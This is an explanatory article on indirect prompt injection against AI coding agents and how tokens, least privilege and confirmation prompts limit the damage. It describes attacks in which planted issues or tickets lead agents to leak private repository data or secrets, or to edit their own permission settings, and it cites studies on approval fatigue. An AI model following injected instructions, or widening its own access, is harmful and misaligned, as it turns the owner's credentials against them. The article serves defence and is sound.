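# Confirmation prompts and access tokens for AI coding agents: how permissions limit the damage from prompt injection

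## How injected text turns a coding agent's access against its owner

An AI coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code, runs commands and calls online services to carry out a developer's request, such as fixing a failing test or going through bug reports from users. It usually has the developer's own access. It runs under the developer's account on the machine and holds an access token, a secret string that lets software act on a service such as GitHub with a set of permissions.

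Much of what a coding agent reads comes from people other than its user. On a public GitHub repository, where a project's code is stored, anyone with an account can normally open an issue, which is a bug report or request in free text. Outsiders can also write comments, web pages and the README files of code that a developer downloads. Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in such material so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) list code repositories, along with emails and documents, among the sources that expose agents to this attack.

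How much harm follows depends largely on which actions the agent may take without a person's approval and what its credentials allow. Developers can change both settings, and neither relies on the model detecting the attack.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, turns some of that text into actions. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe the arrangement as a model calling tools in a loop on a user's behalf. One turn of the loop goes like this:

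1. The harness sends the model the developer's request, along with standing instructions and a description of every available tool.
2. The model replies with text. If it wants something done, the reply contains a tool call: the name of a tool and the arguments for it, such as "list issues" and the name of a repository.
3. The harness compares the call with its settings. It then runs the call, refuses it, or shows a confirmation prompt, which is a request that a person approve this one call before it runs.
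4. The harness adds the result to the text so far, whether that is a file, the output of a command or the body of an issue, and sends everything back to the model for the next turn.

The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. A short request can set off dozens of turns, and the developer doesn't have to see any of them.

Every action passes through the third step, where a conventional program can refuse a call no matter what the model has read. Technical limits on the agent's actions can apply from this step onwards. Everything the agent reads, including any injected text, enters at the fourth step and joins the text the model uses to decide what to do next.

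An MCP server is a program that gives an agent tools for an outside service through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for these connections. GitHub publishes one as an open-source tool, separate from the GitHub platform. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, it connects an agent directly to GitHub's programming interfaces and works on the user's account. The agent can therefore reach the private repositories that the account can reach, if the access token permits it.

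The server also gives the agent more text to read. Christodorescu and colleagues count MCP servers' tool descriptions among the instructions that enter an agent from outside, and a dishonest server can misuse them. The security vendor Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that prompt injection and tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the MCP servers the company had flagged. Because this figure covers only suspicious servers, it is not a rate for MCP servers in general. An attacker doesn't need a dishonest server, because an honest one delivers a stranger's issue to the model word for word.

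### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from other text

DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* compares the problem to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. A language model has no separate channel for data. The developer's request, the harness's standing instructions and the stranger's issue all reach it as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process.

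A harness can put markers around outside material, and companies train their models to give such material less weight. But the markers are also tokens, and training only makes the models less likely to follow instructions in that material. DevClass quotes Simon Willison, an open-source developer, as saying that "LLMs will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens."

A model that spotted every instruction in its input would still have to decide which ones to follow, because an agent that ignored them all would be of little use. A README file may contain instructions for running a project's tests, which the developer wants the agent to follow. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarise an issue on GitLab, a code-hosting service. The issue turns out to depend on a second issue, and the agent decides to summarise both. Text from outside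 has changed the task to the user's benefit. They distinguish this from an attack by where the text came from and how far it moved the task.

Agents handle both of those poorly. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast them with web browsers, which also run code from elsewhere mid-task. A browser can usually identify the address each script came from and confine the script accordingly. An agent has no equally reliable record of where an instruction came from, and training a model to rank its instructions provides, at best, probabilistic confinement.

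Language models are probabilistic, but security engineers want the parts of a system on which its security rests, called the trusted computing base, to behave the same way every time. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a gatekeeper that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time. An attacker can search for the 1% of cases where it fails, and nobody can prove in advance that a language model will always enforce a rule. Christodorescu and colleagues consider provable defences built on such a model "challenging—perhaps impossible", and recommend combining more robust models with limits outside the model.

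### The GitHub demonstration of May 2025

*GitHub MCP Exploited*, published by the Zurich security company Invariant Labs on 26 May 2025, shows step by step how a stranger's text can expose a developer's private data. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up a demonstration account with one public repository, which held a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones, which held personal projects. They connected the account through GitHub's MCP server to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, running Claude 4 Opus.

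The researchers posed as a stranger and opened an issue on the public repository with instructions for any agent that might read it. Then, acting as the owner, they asked the agent to look at the repository's open issues, a routine request for a maintainer. When the agent reached the planted issue, it read from the private repositories, which had no bearing on the request, and opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository. The pull request contained details of the private projects, along with the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

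The agent had proposed this text for the game's README file, and as heise online points out, the text never reached the file. But anyone can read a pull request on a public repository before the owner decides whether to accept it, so the usual review of changes came too late to keep the text private.

The attack did not exploit a bug in the server. Invariant Labs wrote that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server, and that any agent using it was exposed, whatever the model. DevClass likewise found everything "working as designed". Invariant nonetheless announced a "critical vulnerability" in GitHub's server, which is hard to reconcile with its own explanation.

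By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm individual tool calls, so a user who read the prompts could have stopped the agent before it opened a private repository. Invariant said that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does. That may well be true, but Invariant gave no figure, and DevClass reported it as something the researchers suspected. Invariant also didn't say how many times it ran the attack or how often it failed, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often it would.

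Invariant also had a commercial interest, since its post promotes two of its products, a scanner and a tool for enforcing rules on agents, and invites readers into an early-access programme. Invariant claimed, without giving numbers, that many off-the-shelf injection detectors miss the attack. Its first recommendation, to let the agent reach only the repositories it needs, is still sound, because a token restricted to the public repository would have kept the private ones out of reach. Invariant thought token permissions were often too rigid and proposed its own rule that an agent may access only one repository per session.

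Another proposal would add an optional filter to the GitHub server so that the agent sees only issues and comments from people who can already change the repository. DevClass called this interesting but crude, since it would probably hide many useful contributions from outsiders. Reading what outsiders write is a large part of the work on a public project.

An attacker can use an agent to steal data if the agent has access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Willison called this combination a "lethal trifecta". If any one of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails. But the trifecta covers only theft. An agent with permission to delete a branch can do damage without reading a secret or sending anything out.

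### How often current models still follow injected instructions

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection since Claude 4 Opus. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) reproduces benchmark figures that put an attacker's chance of success against Claude Opus 5 at 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 20.0% within 15 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. TechFeed notes that the benchmark mixes coding with general tool use and graphical interface tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. For coding alone, VentureBeat reports that the older Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained environment.

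Anthropic published these results about its own models, although it built the mixed benchmark with the testing company Gray Swan and the two government institutes. Even if the results are accurate, attacks could still do harm, because an attacker can plant the same text in many places with little effort. If the 0.2% rate carried over to everyday use, which nobody has shown, a planted issue read by 1,000 agents would hijack about two of them, and the damage would depend on what those two had permission to do.

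More training on known attacks does not reliably close the gap. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology retrained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on two collections of successful attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that the larger collection, with 7,132 attacks, produced a weaker defence than the smaller one, with 4,282. In the worst results, unfamiliar attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other model in 11. The team had picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the results apply to known weak spots. The researchers attribute the weaker defence at least partly to automated attack tools, which keep rewording the same few tricks. With the team's own training method, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded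 less than 0.5% of the time on a public test bed, but attackers who revised their text over some 250 tries still succeeded on as many as 10% of the weak spots.

Other models did badly even when nobody hid the request. AE Studio gave nine coding agents, running on different models, a bug to fix and a token to keep secret. On a help forum, 24 other agents demanded the token in return for assistance. Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* reports that the coding agents posted the token in 15% of 181 trials, compared with 2% on an ordinary forum. Most of the leaked tokens came from agents running DeepSeek and GLM-5.3, which anyone can download and run. This was a hackathon experiment, and open pressure differs from a hidden instruction, so its figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. Still, a team that picks a model for its price cannot assume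 that Anthropic's figures apply to that model.

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### The confused deputy

Engineers encountered the same problem decades before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's system directory contained a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The engineers gave the compiler permission to write to that directory so it could record usage statistics in a file there. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output.

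The billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the billing file's name and told the compiler to write its debugging output to that file. The compiler had permission to write in the directory, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler used its own permission to alter that file on behalf of a user who had no right to do so. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler drawing authority from both the user who had started it and the licence that came with its place in the directory. It "serves two masters", he wrote, and had no way to specify which master's authority applied to a particular write.

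An injected coding agent is in much the same position. A stranger who writes an issue can't access the owner's private repositories, but the agent can, through the owner's token. As Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of Ox Security told Infosecurity Magazine about such attacks, "The agent already has the permissions it needs." The agent is a more dangerous deputy than the compiler because a stranger who takes control of it can choose the operation as well as its target, and string several operations together. Tymshare's user could only redirect a single write that the compiler was going to make anyway.

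Hardy also asked when the compiler had become faulty, since the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. He answered that the code became wrong when the engineers added the licence. The GitHub demonstration is similar. An agent that reads public issues but cannot access private data has none to leak. The danger appears when someone connects a more powerful token, and a review that looks only for bugs will miss it because the code has not changed.

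Hardy doubted that adding checks would work. Checking for the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files unguarded, and the rules for opening a file had already grown to fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Tymshare tried a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but soon ran into applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without a capability for the billing file could not have passed it as the output.

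*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, revived the idea for AI agents. Access tokens, as developers usually use them, fall short of it because the agent presents the same token for every request. Whether the request originated with the owner or with a stranger's issue, GitHub receives a valid token.

### Least privilege

Even if nobody can guarantee that injected text will not mislead a coding agent, the agent's owner can limit its access. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes this as the principle of least privilege: every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. The principle limits the damage from mistakes as well as attacks, so it does not depend on knowing in advance what will go wrong.

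Tymshare's compiler shows that the principle limits the damage a confused program can do but doesn't prevent the confusion. If the compiler had been allowed to write only to its statistics file, the billing records would have survived. But a user could still have ruined the statistics file by naming it as the destination for debugging output, and Hardy notes that this file needs protection too.

The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper defines three terms that apply here. A "principal" is the entity to which a system grants authorisations and which it holds accountable. An agent using its owner's token acts as the owner, so it is not a separate principal. "Confinement" means letting a borrowed program use data while making sure that it cannot release the data, and this is what failed in the GitHub demonstration. A coding agent's confirmation prompt is a "prescript", a rule that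 someone must follow before gaining access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a compiler, because a compiler's programmers know its job when they write it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to post a comment on one GitLab issue saying that the work is finished. In GitLab, the agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions, and by then it may already have read a stranger's text. A developer who creates a token once and uses it for weeks has to choose permissions for tasks that nobody has thought of yet, which makes it tempting to grant more access than those tasks will need.

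### Blast radius as an overlap of two sets

The blast radius of an injected agent is everything it can do before a person or a technical limit stops it. This definition is more useful when we split the agent's possible actions into pairs of an operation and a resource, such as reading the "billing" repository or opening a pull request in the "website" repository.

Let *A* be the set of pairs that run without a person's approval, and *C* the set of pairs that the agent's credentials authorise. The blast radius is their overlap, *A* ∩ *C*, because an injected agent can freely carry out only the pairs in both sets. The service will refuse a pair that is in *A* but not *C*, and a pair that is in *C* but not *A* has to wait for someone to approve it. For files and commands on the developer's own machine, the permissions of the operating-system account serve as the credentials.

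Suppose a developer has a public repository, "website", and a private one, "billing", and only three operations exist: reading, opening a pull request and deleting a branch. That makes six pairs of repository and operation. The agent's token initially authorises all six, and the harness requires approval only before deleting a branch.

| Settings | Runs without approval (*A*) | Credentials authorise (*C*) | Blast radius (*A* ∩ *C*) |
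|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Read and open pull requests in both repositories (4 pairs) | All three operations in both repositories (6 pairs) | Read and open pull requests in both repositories (4 pairs) |
| Token covers "website" only | As at the start (4 pairs) | All three operations in "website" (3 pairs) | Read and open pull requests in "website" (2 pairs) |
| Prompt before every pull request | Read both repositories (2 pairs) | All three operations in both repositories (6 pairs) | Read both repositories (2 pairs) |
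| Both changes | Read both repositories (2 pairs) | All three operations in "website" (3 pairs) | Read "website" (1 pair) |

With the original settings, a planted issue can repeat the Invariant attack, in which the agent reads "billing" and publishes the contents in a pull request on "website". The narrower token prevents this by keeping the agent from reading the private text. The extra prompt still lets the agent read "billing", so the secret stays private only if someone checks the pull request when prompted and refuses it.

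Shrinking either set never enlarges the overlap, but it does not always reduce it. If the developer replaces the original token with one that cannot delete branches, the blast radius remains four pairs, because the harness already required confirmation before each deletion. The change is still worth making, because the developer might approve a deletion by mistake. The number of pairs is also a poor measure of harm. Deleting a branch nobody has copied may do more damage than reading fifty public files, and two pairs that are harmless separately can together cause a leak.

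The sets can also change after the developer defines them. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Amp, a coding agent from the company Sourcegraph, in which injected text led the agent to change its own settings file, including the list of commands that run automatically. An agent that can do this can enlarge *A* by itself. In another case, a planted ticket in the project tracker Jira led the code editor Cursor to leak secrets that could include a developer's credentials for Amazon's cloud. Anyone who holds such a credential can do whatever it authorises, so the damage can spread beyond the original *C*. The Cursor attack worked only where the developer had switched off approval for the Jira connection or let the agent run more or less unattended.

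The harness enforces *A* on the developer's machine, while GitHub enforces *C* on its own servers, where changing the agent's local settings has no effect. Unlike *C*, *A* also depends on people. A confirmation prompt nominally removes a pair from *A*, but as DevClass observes, it protects people only if they carefully check the details of the action they are approving.

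## Asking a person to confirm each action

A confirmation prompt shows the developer the tool's name and some or all of its arguments, such as a shell command, a file path or the text of a pull request. The developer has to decide whether to approve the action from a few lines of text, often in the middle of other work.

### What the prompt leaves out

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, imagine a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. Planted instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is ordinary. The confirmation prompt looks normal because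 it doesn't show how the agent made the file.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the call with earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the call itself. The theft in the GitHub demonstration was largely cumulative. Coding agents routinely open pull requests, and the confirmation prompt would have looked much the same whether the instruction came from the owner or from a stranger's issue. The owner would have had to read the proposed text and notice the private details to stop the theft at that point.

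Prompts also show commands rather than their effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks like routine installation, but as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out, approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. To find out what that code does, the user has to read the script and perhaps the files it calls. Uninformative prompts contributed to the incident in 31 of the 290 reports that the paper examined, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking. These counts cover only reported incidents, so they do not show how often prompts fail in everyday use.

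Even a developer who understands the command needs assurance that the harness will run exactly that command. Hossain and colleagues cite research on coding agents in which the executed action differed from the approved one. They recommend that the harness take the action's details from its own record instead of the agent's description, and check again if the arguments change after the review.

### Whether a prompt appears at all

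Whether the user sees a prompt depends largely on the host, the program that runs the agent and connects it to MCP servers. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) describes a test of several hosts with a small MCP server whose one destructive tool deleted a note. One version of the server only labelled the tool as destructive, another requested the user's confirmation and refused to act without it, and a third required the caller to set a confirmation flag.

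Under their default settings, the coding agent Opencode and four software kits for building agents deleted the note without asking anyone when they had the label alone. The confirmation flag didn't help either, because the model set it itself. Two other coding agents, Crush and OpenAI's Codex CLI, showed a dialog before any call reached the server, and when Codex CLI ran with no user present, it refused all three versions. A developer who connects an MCP server therefore cannot count on its labels to produce a prompt, or on a flag the model can set as evidence that a person confirmed the action.

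The name of a setting can also be misleading. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the setting was "Needs approval", and the browser's log marked the call as not requiring approval. ChatGPT asked about every action covered by a permission in its ordinary chat mode, but its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking.

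### What approval rates can and cannot prove

Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company blames approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying close attention to prompts after approving many of them.

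The figures fit that explanation, but they would also fit a careful user. Suppose a developer sees 1,000 prompts, ten of them for harmful calls. A developer who reads every word and refuses only those ten approves 99% of the prompts. One who refuses 30 at random approves 97% and will probably let all ten harmful calls through. When harmful calls are rare, the overall approval rate is almost no guide to how often people refuse them. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rise from 93% to 97% also doesn't prove that users grew more careless, since neither post explains how the company counted or whether the users were comparable.

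Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users evidently do object when they have a reason to. But the gap is weak evidence that they check plans more closely for danger, because a developer may reject a safe plan when another design would be better, while a request to list a folder's contents seldom involves a question of preference.

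In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. The researchers warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

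Developers who carefully review the code their agents write don't necessarily review confirmation prompts as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, the share was 61%, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do so than the others (70% against 43%). This link remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might otherwise have explained it. The data are self-reported and come from volunteers who do not represent developers in general.

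The pattern is much older than coding agents. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which few Android users paid attention to, or understood, the permissions an app requested at installation, and a 2010 field experiment in which people accepted consent dialogs that resembled familiar boilerplate. More encouragingly, 2013 research on browser warnings found that a warning's effectiveness depended strongly on its design. Those dialogs mostly concerned a fixed list of permissions or a single website. A coding agent's prompts are harder to judge because the agent chooses new commands as it works.

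### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure how often people refuse a harmful call, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

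The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that approves or blocks calls in a person's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers blocked six that the reviewer allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

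| | Automatic reviewer blocked it | Automatic reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The human testers caught only about 5% of the commands that got past the software reviewer. Adding their refusals to the reviewer's would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The sample is large enough that chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way, but there are stronger reasons for caution. Anthropic published the result in the same post that announced its reviewer as the new default, so a low score for people suited it. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which helps, but the post does not list the planted commands. It also omits how many safe commands the testers or the reviewer wrongly refused during the study, which matters because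 a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

The setting probably made the testers less cautious than a developer at work. They had no production database to lose and no colleagues to answer to, and they presumably wanted to finish their tasks. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. The study therefore doesn't show how a developer would have responded to the same command in a repository that mattered to them.

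The catch rate for real injection attacks could be even lower. No attacker had steered the agent towards the planted command or tried to make it fit the task. The danger was also clear from the command alone, and confirmation prompts are best at revealing that kind of violation. If an injected agent asked to send an ordinary-looking file to an ordinary-looking address, the person approving it would have less to notice.

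Anthropic also reported that testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but each session contained only one planted command, so the two rates come from different testers rather than the same testers early and late in a session. Those who reached their 50th prompt may have been approving prompts quickly from the start. Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would not explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session.

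Simon Willison, who coined the term "lethal trifecta", found the main result easy to believe. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), he agreed that "Confirmation fatigue is real" and that constant approval requests would not produce safe behaviour. He asked for more independent confirmation of the separate claims about prompt injection in the post he was discussing.

### Other experiments with people

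No other study here repeats Anthropic's design, but three tested people in related situations. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 proposed actions, half of them malicious, in scenarios about email, shared documents and purchasing. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the action, approved 66 of 120 malicious actions (55%). They caught the other 45%, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

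*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, though no attacker was involved. The 34 participants who were asked to confirm every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time. Approval depended heavily on the action: 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of the approvals may have been sensible, since users can welcome help they did not ask for.

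Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people tasks to complete with agents that the researchers had compromised. Of those who saw only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% later reported noticing anything unusual, compared with 25.0% of those whose work was interrupted at the suspicious output by an alert they had to acknowledge. Technical expertise did not protect people. When the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the IT professionals with the disclaimer noticed, compared with 8.1% of other users. The paper gives conflicting group sizes, so the differences are uncertain. The study measured only what people noticed and not what they approved.

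The results vary mainly with how much reason people had to expect trouble. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people only had to judge requests, and half of the requests were malicious. In the other two, people had work to finish or a longer series of mostly legitimate actions to review, although Yan's participants still refused more than half of the unrequested actions. Ordinary coding most resembles Anthropic's set-up, because developers see many safe prompts while concentrating on something else. It is therefore reasonable to expect them to catch well under half of malicious actions, but nobody has established the rate for developers working on their own projects.

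### When an attack takes several steps

An attack may need more than one call, which gives the developer several chances to stop it. If the developer catches each harmful step independently with probability *p*, the probability that all *k* steps pass is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The table applies this formula to the rate after 50 or more prompts in Anthropic's experiment, the overall rate in that experiment, and the rate for conventional prompts in Hossain and colleagues' study.

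| Chance of catching each step (*p*) | One step passes | Both of two steps pass | All five steps pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 13.6% | 86% | 75% | 48% |
| 45% | 55% | 30% | 5% |

An attack that needs five approvals would still succeed about half the time if the user had a 13.6% chance of stopping it at each one, and would nearly always fail if that chance were 45%. But an attacker has good reason to use as few steps as possible, and the GitHub demonstration needed little more than reading private repositories and opening a pull request.

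The five catches are probably not independent, because the same person answers all five prompts. Suppose that 13.6% of developers read everything and catch every harmful step, while the rest read nothing. The average catch rate is the same as before, but all five steps now pass 86% of the time instead of 48%, because more prompts don't help someone who never reads them. Real developers fall between these extremes. Whenever they differ in how carefully they read, the formula that assumes independence overstates how much protection a series of prompts gives.

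The steps also affect one another. An odd request may put a developer on guard for the next one, or approving it may make the next one feel familiar. In a cumulative attack, every step may look harmless, including the decisive one. The calculation also assumes that one refusal ends the attack, but an injected agent can try a different call to achieve the same goal. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing a single action and refusing the whole approach.

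### Fewer prompts, for actions with serious consequences

Careful reading takes time that few developers will spend on every command. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with a conventional prompt. Adding the exact arguments reduced unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps reduced them to 32.5%. The researchers' own prompt contained the same facts as the log but plainly stated their combined consequence, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. With this prompt, volunteers approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests and took a median of 33 seconds.

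The researchers could not rule out that the last improvement, from 32.5% to 24.2%, was chance. The better-informed volunteers also refused slightly more legitimate requests. Still, most of the gain came from giving people information that conventional prompts leave out. Answering these prompts takes time. At 33 seconds each, 100 a day would take 55 minutes, while five would take less than three. A developer might reasonably accept five a day, but would almost certainly approve 100 without reading them.

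This is the best argument for reserving prompts for actions that are hard to reverse or that reach beyond the developer's own workspace, such as deleting shared data, publishing text, changing a production system or using a credential for a new purpose. Developers already sort requests in roughly this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they took more care when checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. In the GitHub demonstration, one prompt before publication, stating that the text contained material from a private repository, would have helped the owner more than a dozen prompts for reading files.

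Showing people fewer prompts does not necessarily make them read the rest. In Yan's study, one group set rules in advance for what the assistant could do, and mostly chose "ask". They received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions put to them, compared with 40.3% in the group that answered every prompt. The comparison is imperfect, because people who had chosen "never" did not see the relevant prompts and Yan did not assign all of the participants at random. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main danger when harmful requests are rare, as they would be in ordinary use, but their study did not test that condition.

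The timing of confirmation prompts matters as well as their number. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared ways of asking for confirmation during multi-step tasks. According to Salerno and colleagues, its 48 participants preferred checkpoints during the task to a single confirmation at the end. The study dealt with agents' errors rather than attacks, and the participants' preference doesn't show that checkpoints are safer. But a confirmation at the end comes too late to prevent irreversible damage.

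A developer who reviews the agent's plan makes one decision while still thinking about the task. The review can reveal, before the agent carries out the plan, that it has misunderstood the request or intends to access or change more than it should. It offers less protection against injection, because the agent may write a harmless plan and get it approved before opening the stranger's issue and reading the planted instructions. The approved plan then helps only if the harness or the developer compares later actions with it and stops those that don't fit the plan.

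When Anthropic made automatic review the default, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It had conceded in March that letting its automatic reviewer decide was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

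## Always-allow rules and what they cover

Most coding agents let a developer approve a call and opt out of prompts for similar calls. The harness stores that choice as an always-allow rule, and every later call that matches the rule runs without a prompt. A few such rules can remove most of a day's prompts. But the developer decides while looking at one call, and the rule also covers calls that nobody has seen yet.

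### From one approval to a stored rule

When Claude Code prompts for permission to run a project's tests with "npm test", the developer has up to four answers, according to Anthropic's documentation. The developer can approve the command once, approve it and stop the prompts for "npm test *", approve it and switch to auto mode (where the automatic reviewer takes over), or refuse. The asterisk stands for any text, so the second answer covers more than the command shown.

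Claude Code saves an always-allow rule in a settings file at the top of the repository and applies it to later sessions anywhere in that repository. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, an approval for editing files lasts only until the session ends. If one line contains several commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five. It doesn't offer to save a rule when the prompt cannot show everything the rule would allow.

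OpenAI's Codex keeps saved approvals in the user's own rules file and loads that file at startup in every project, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. An approval from a weekend experiment therefore still applies when the developer opens an employer's main repository. Microsoft's editor VS Code runs GitHub's Copilot agent. According to Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*, developers using VS Code can make an approval last for the current session, the current project or all future sessions, and can approve either the exact command or something wider. A separate command clears all saved tool approvals, as Microsoft's *Use tools in chat* explains.

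An approval that lasts only one session can still be very broad. In Copilot's command-line version, which is separate from VS Code, the agent might ask to delete one file with the "rm" command. If the developer approves for the whole session, the agent can then run any other "rm" command without asking. GitHub gives the example of one that deletes everything in the current folder.

A repository can also contain allow rules, because teams often share their settings along with their code. If the harness applied these rules immediately, a stranger could approve commands in advance by putting rules in a repository. Claude Code therefore lists a project's allow rules in a dialog and applies them only after the developer accepts. Codex loads a project's rules only if the developer has marked the project as trusted.

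### How the harness matches later calls

The harness checks each new call against the stored patterns but doesn't evaluate the call's purpose. In Claude Code, a shell rule without an asterisk matches one exact command. "git log *" matches every command that displays a project's history, while "git *" matches everything the version-control program Git can do, including publishing code and discarding work. When one line contains several commands, Claude Code requires each to be allowed, so a rule for a harmless command doesn't also allow a second command.

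Codex treats a command as a list of words and checks whether it begins with the words in the rule. It splits simple lines into separate commands, as Claude Code does. It leaves more complicated scripts whole, so a narrow rule doesn't match them. If several rules match the same call, the strictest one applies in both products, even when a more lenient rule is more specific.

The products differ in what an allow rule permits. A sandbox is an operating-system boundary that limits which files and network addresses a process can reach. In Codex, an allow rule runs the command outside the sandbox without a prompt. In VS Code, according to Microsoft's *Use tools with agents*, approving a command does not expand its sandbox access. If a developer approves a download program in both products and the VS Code sandbox blocks the network, the program can reach the network in Codex but not in VS Code,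 where approval only removes the prompt. Claude Code can, by default, retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and Anthropic warns that an allow rule can approve the retry without a prompt. A stricter sandbox setting turns these retries off.

Cursor runs calls on its allowlist immediately. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a default setting in which other shell commands run in a sandbox when they can, and an automatic reviewer checks calls that don't run there. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the documentation, records that in June Cursor began describing both the allowlist and the reviewer as "best-effort guardrails".

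| Product | What a stored approval matches | What happens to other calls by default | Setting that removes approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A command's text, with an asterisk for any text, or an MCP tool's name | Most reads and project edits run; an automatic reviewer checks most other calls | Bypass mode |
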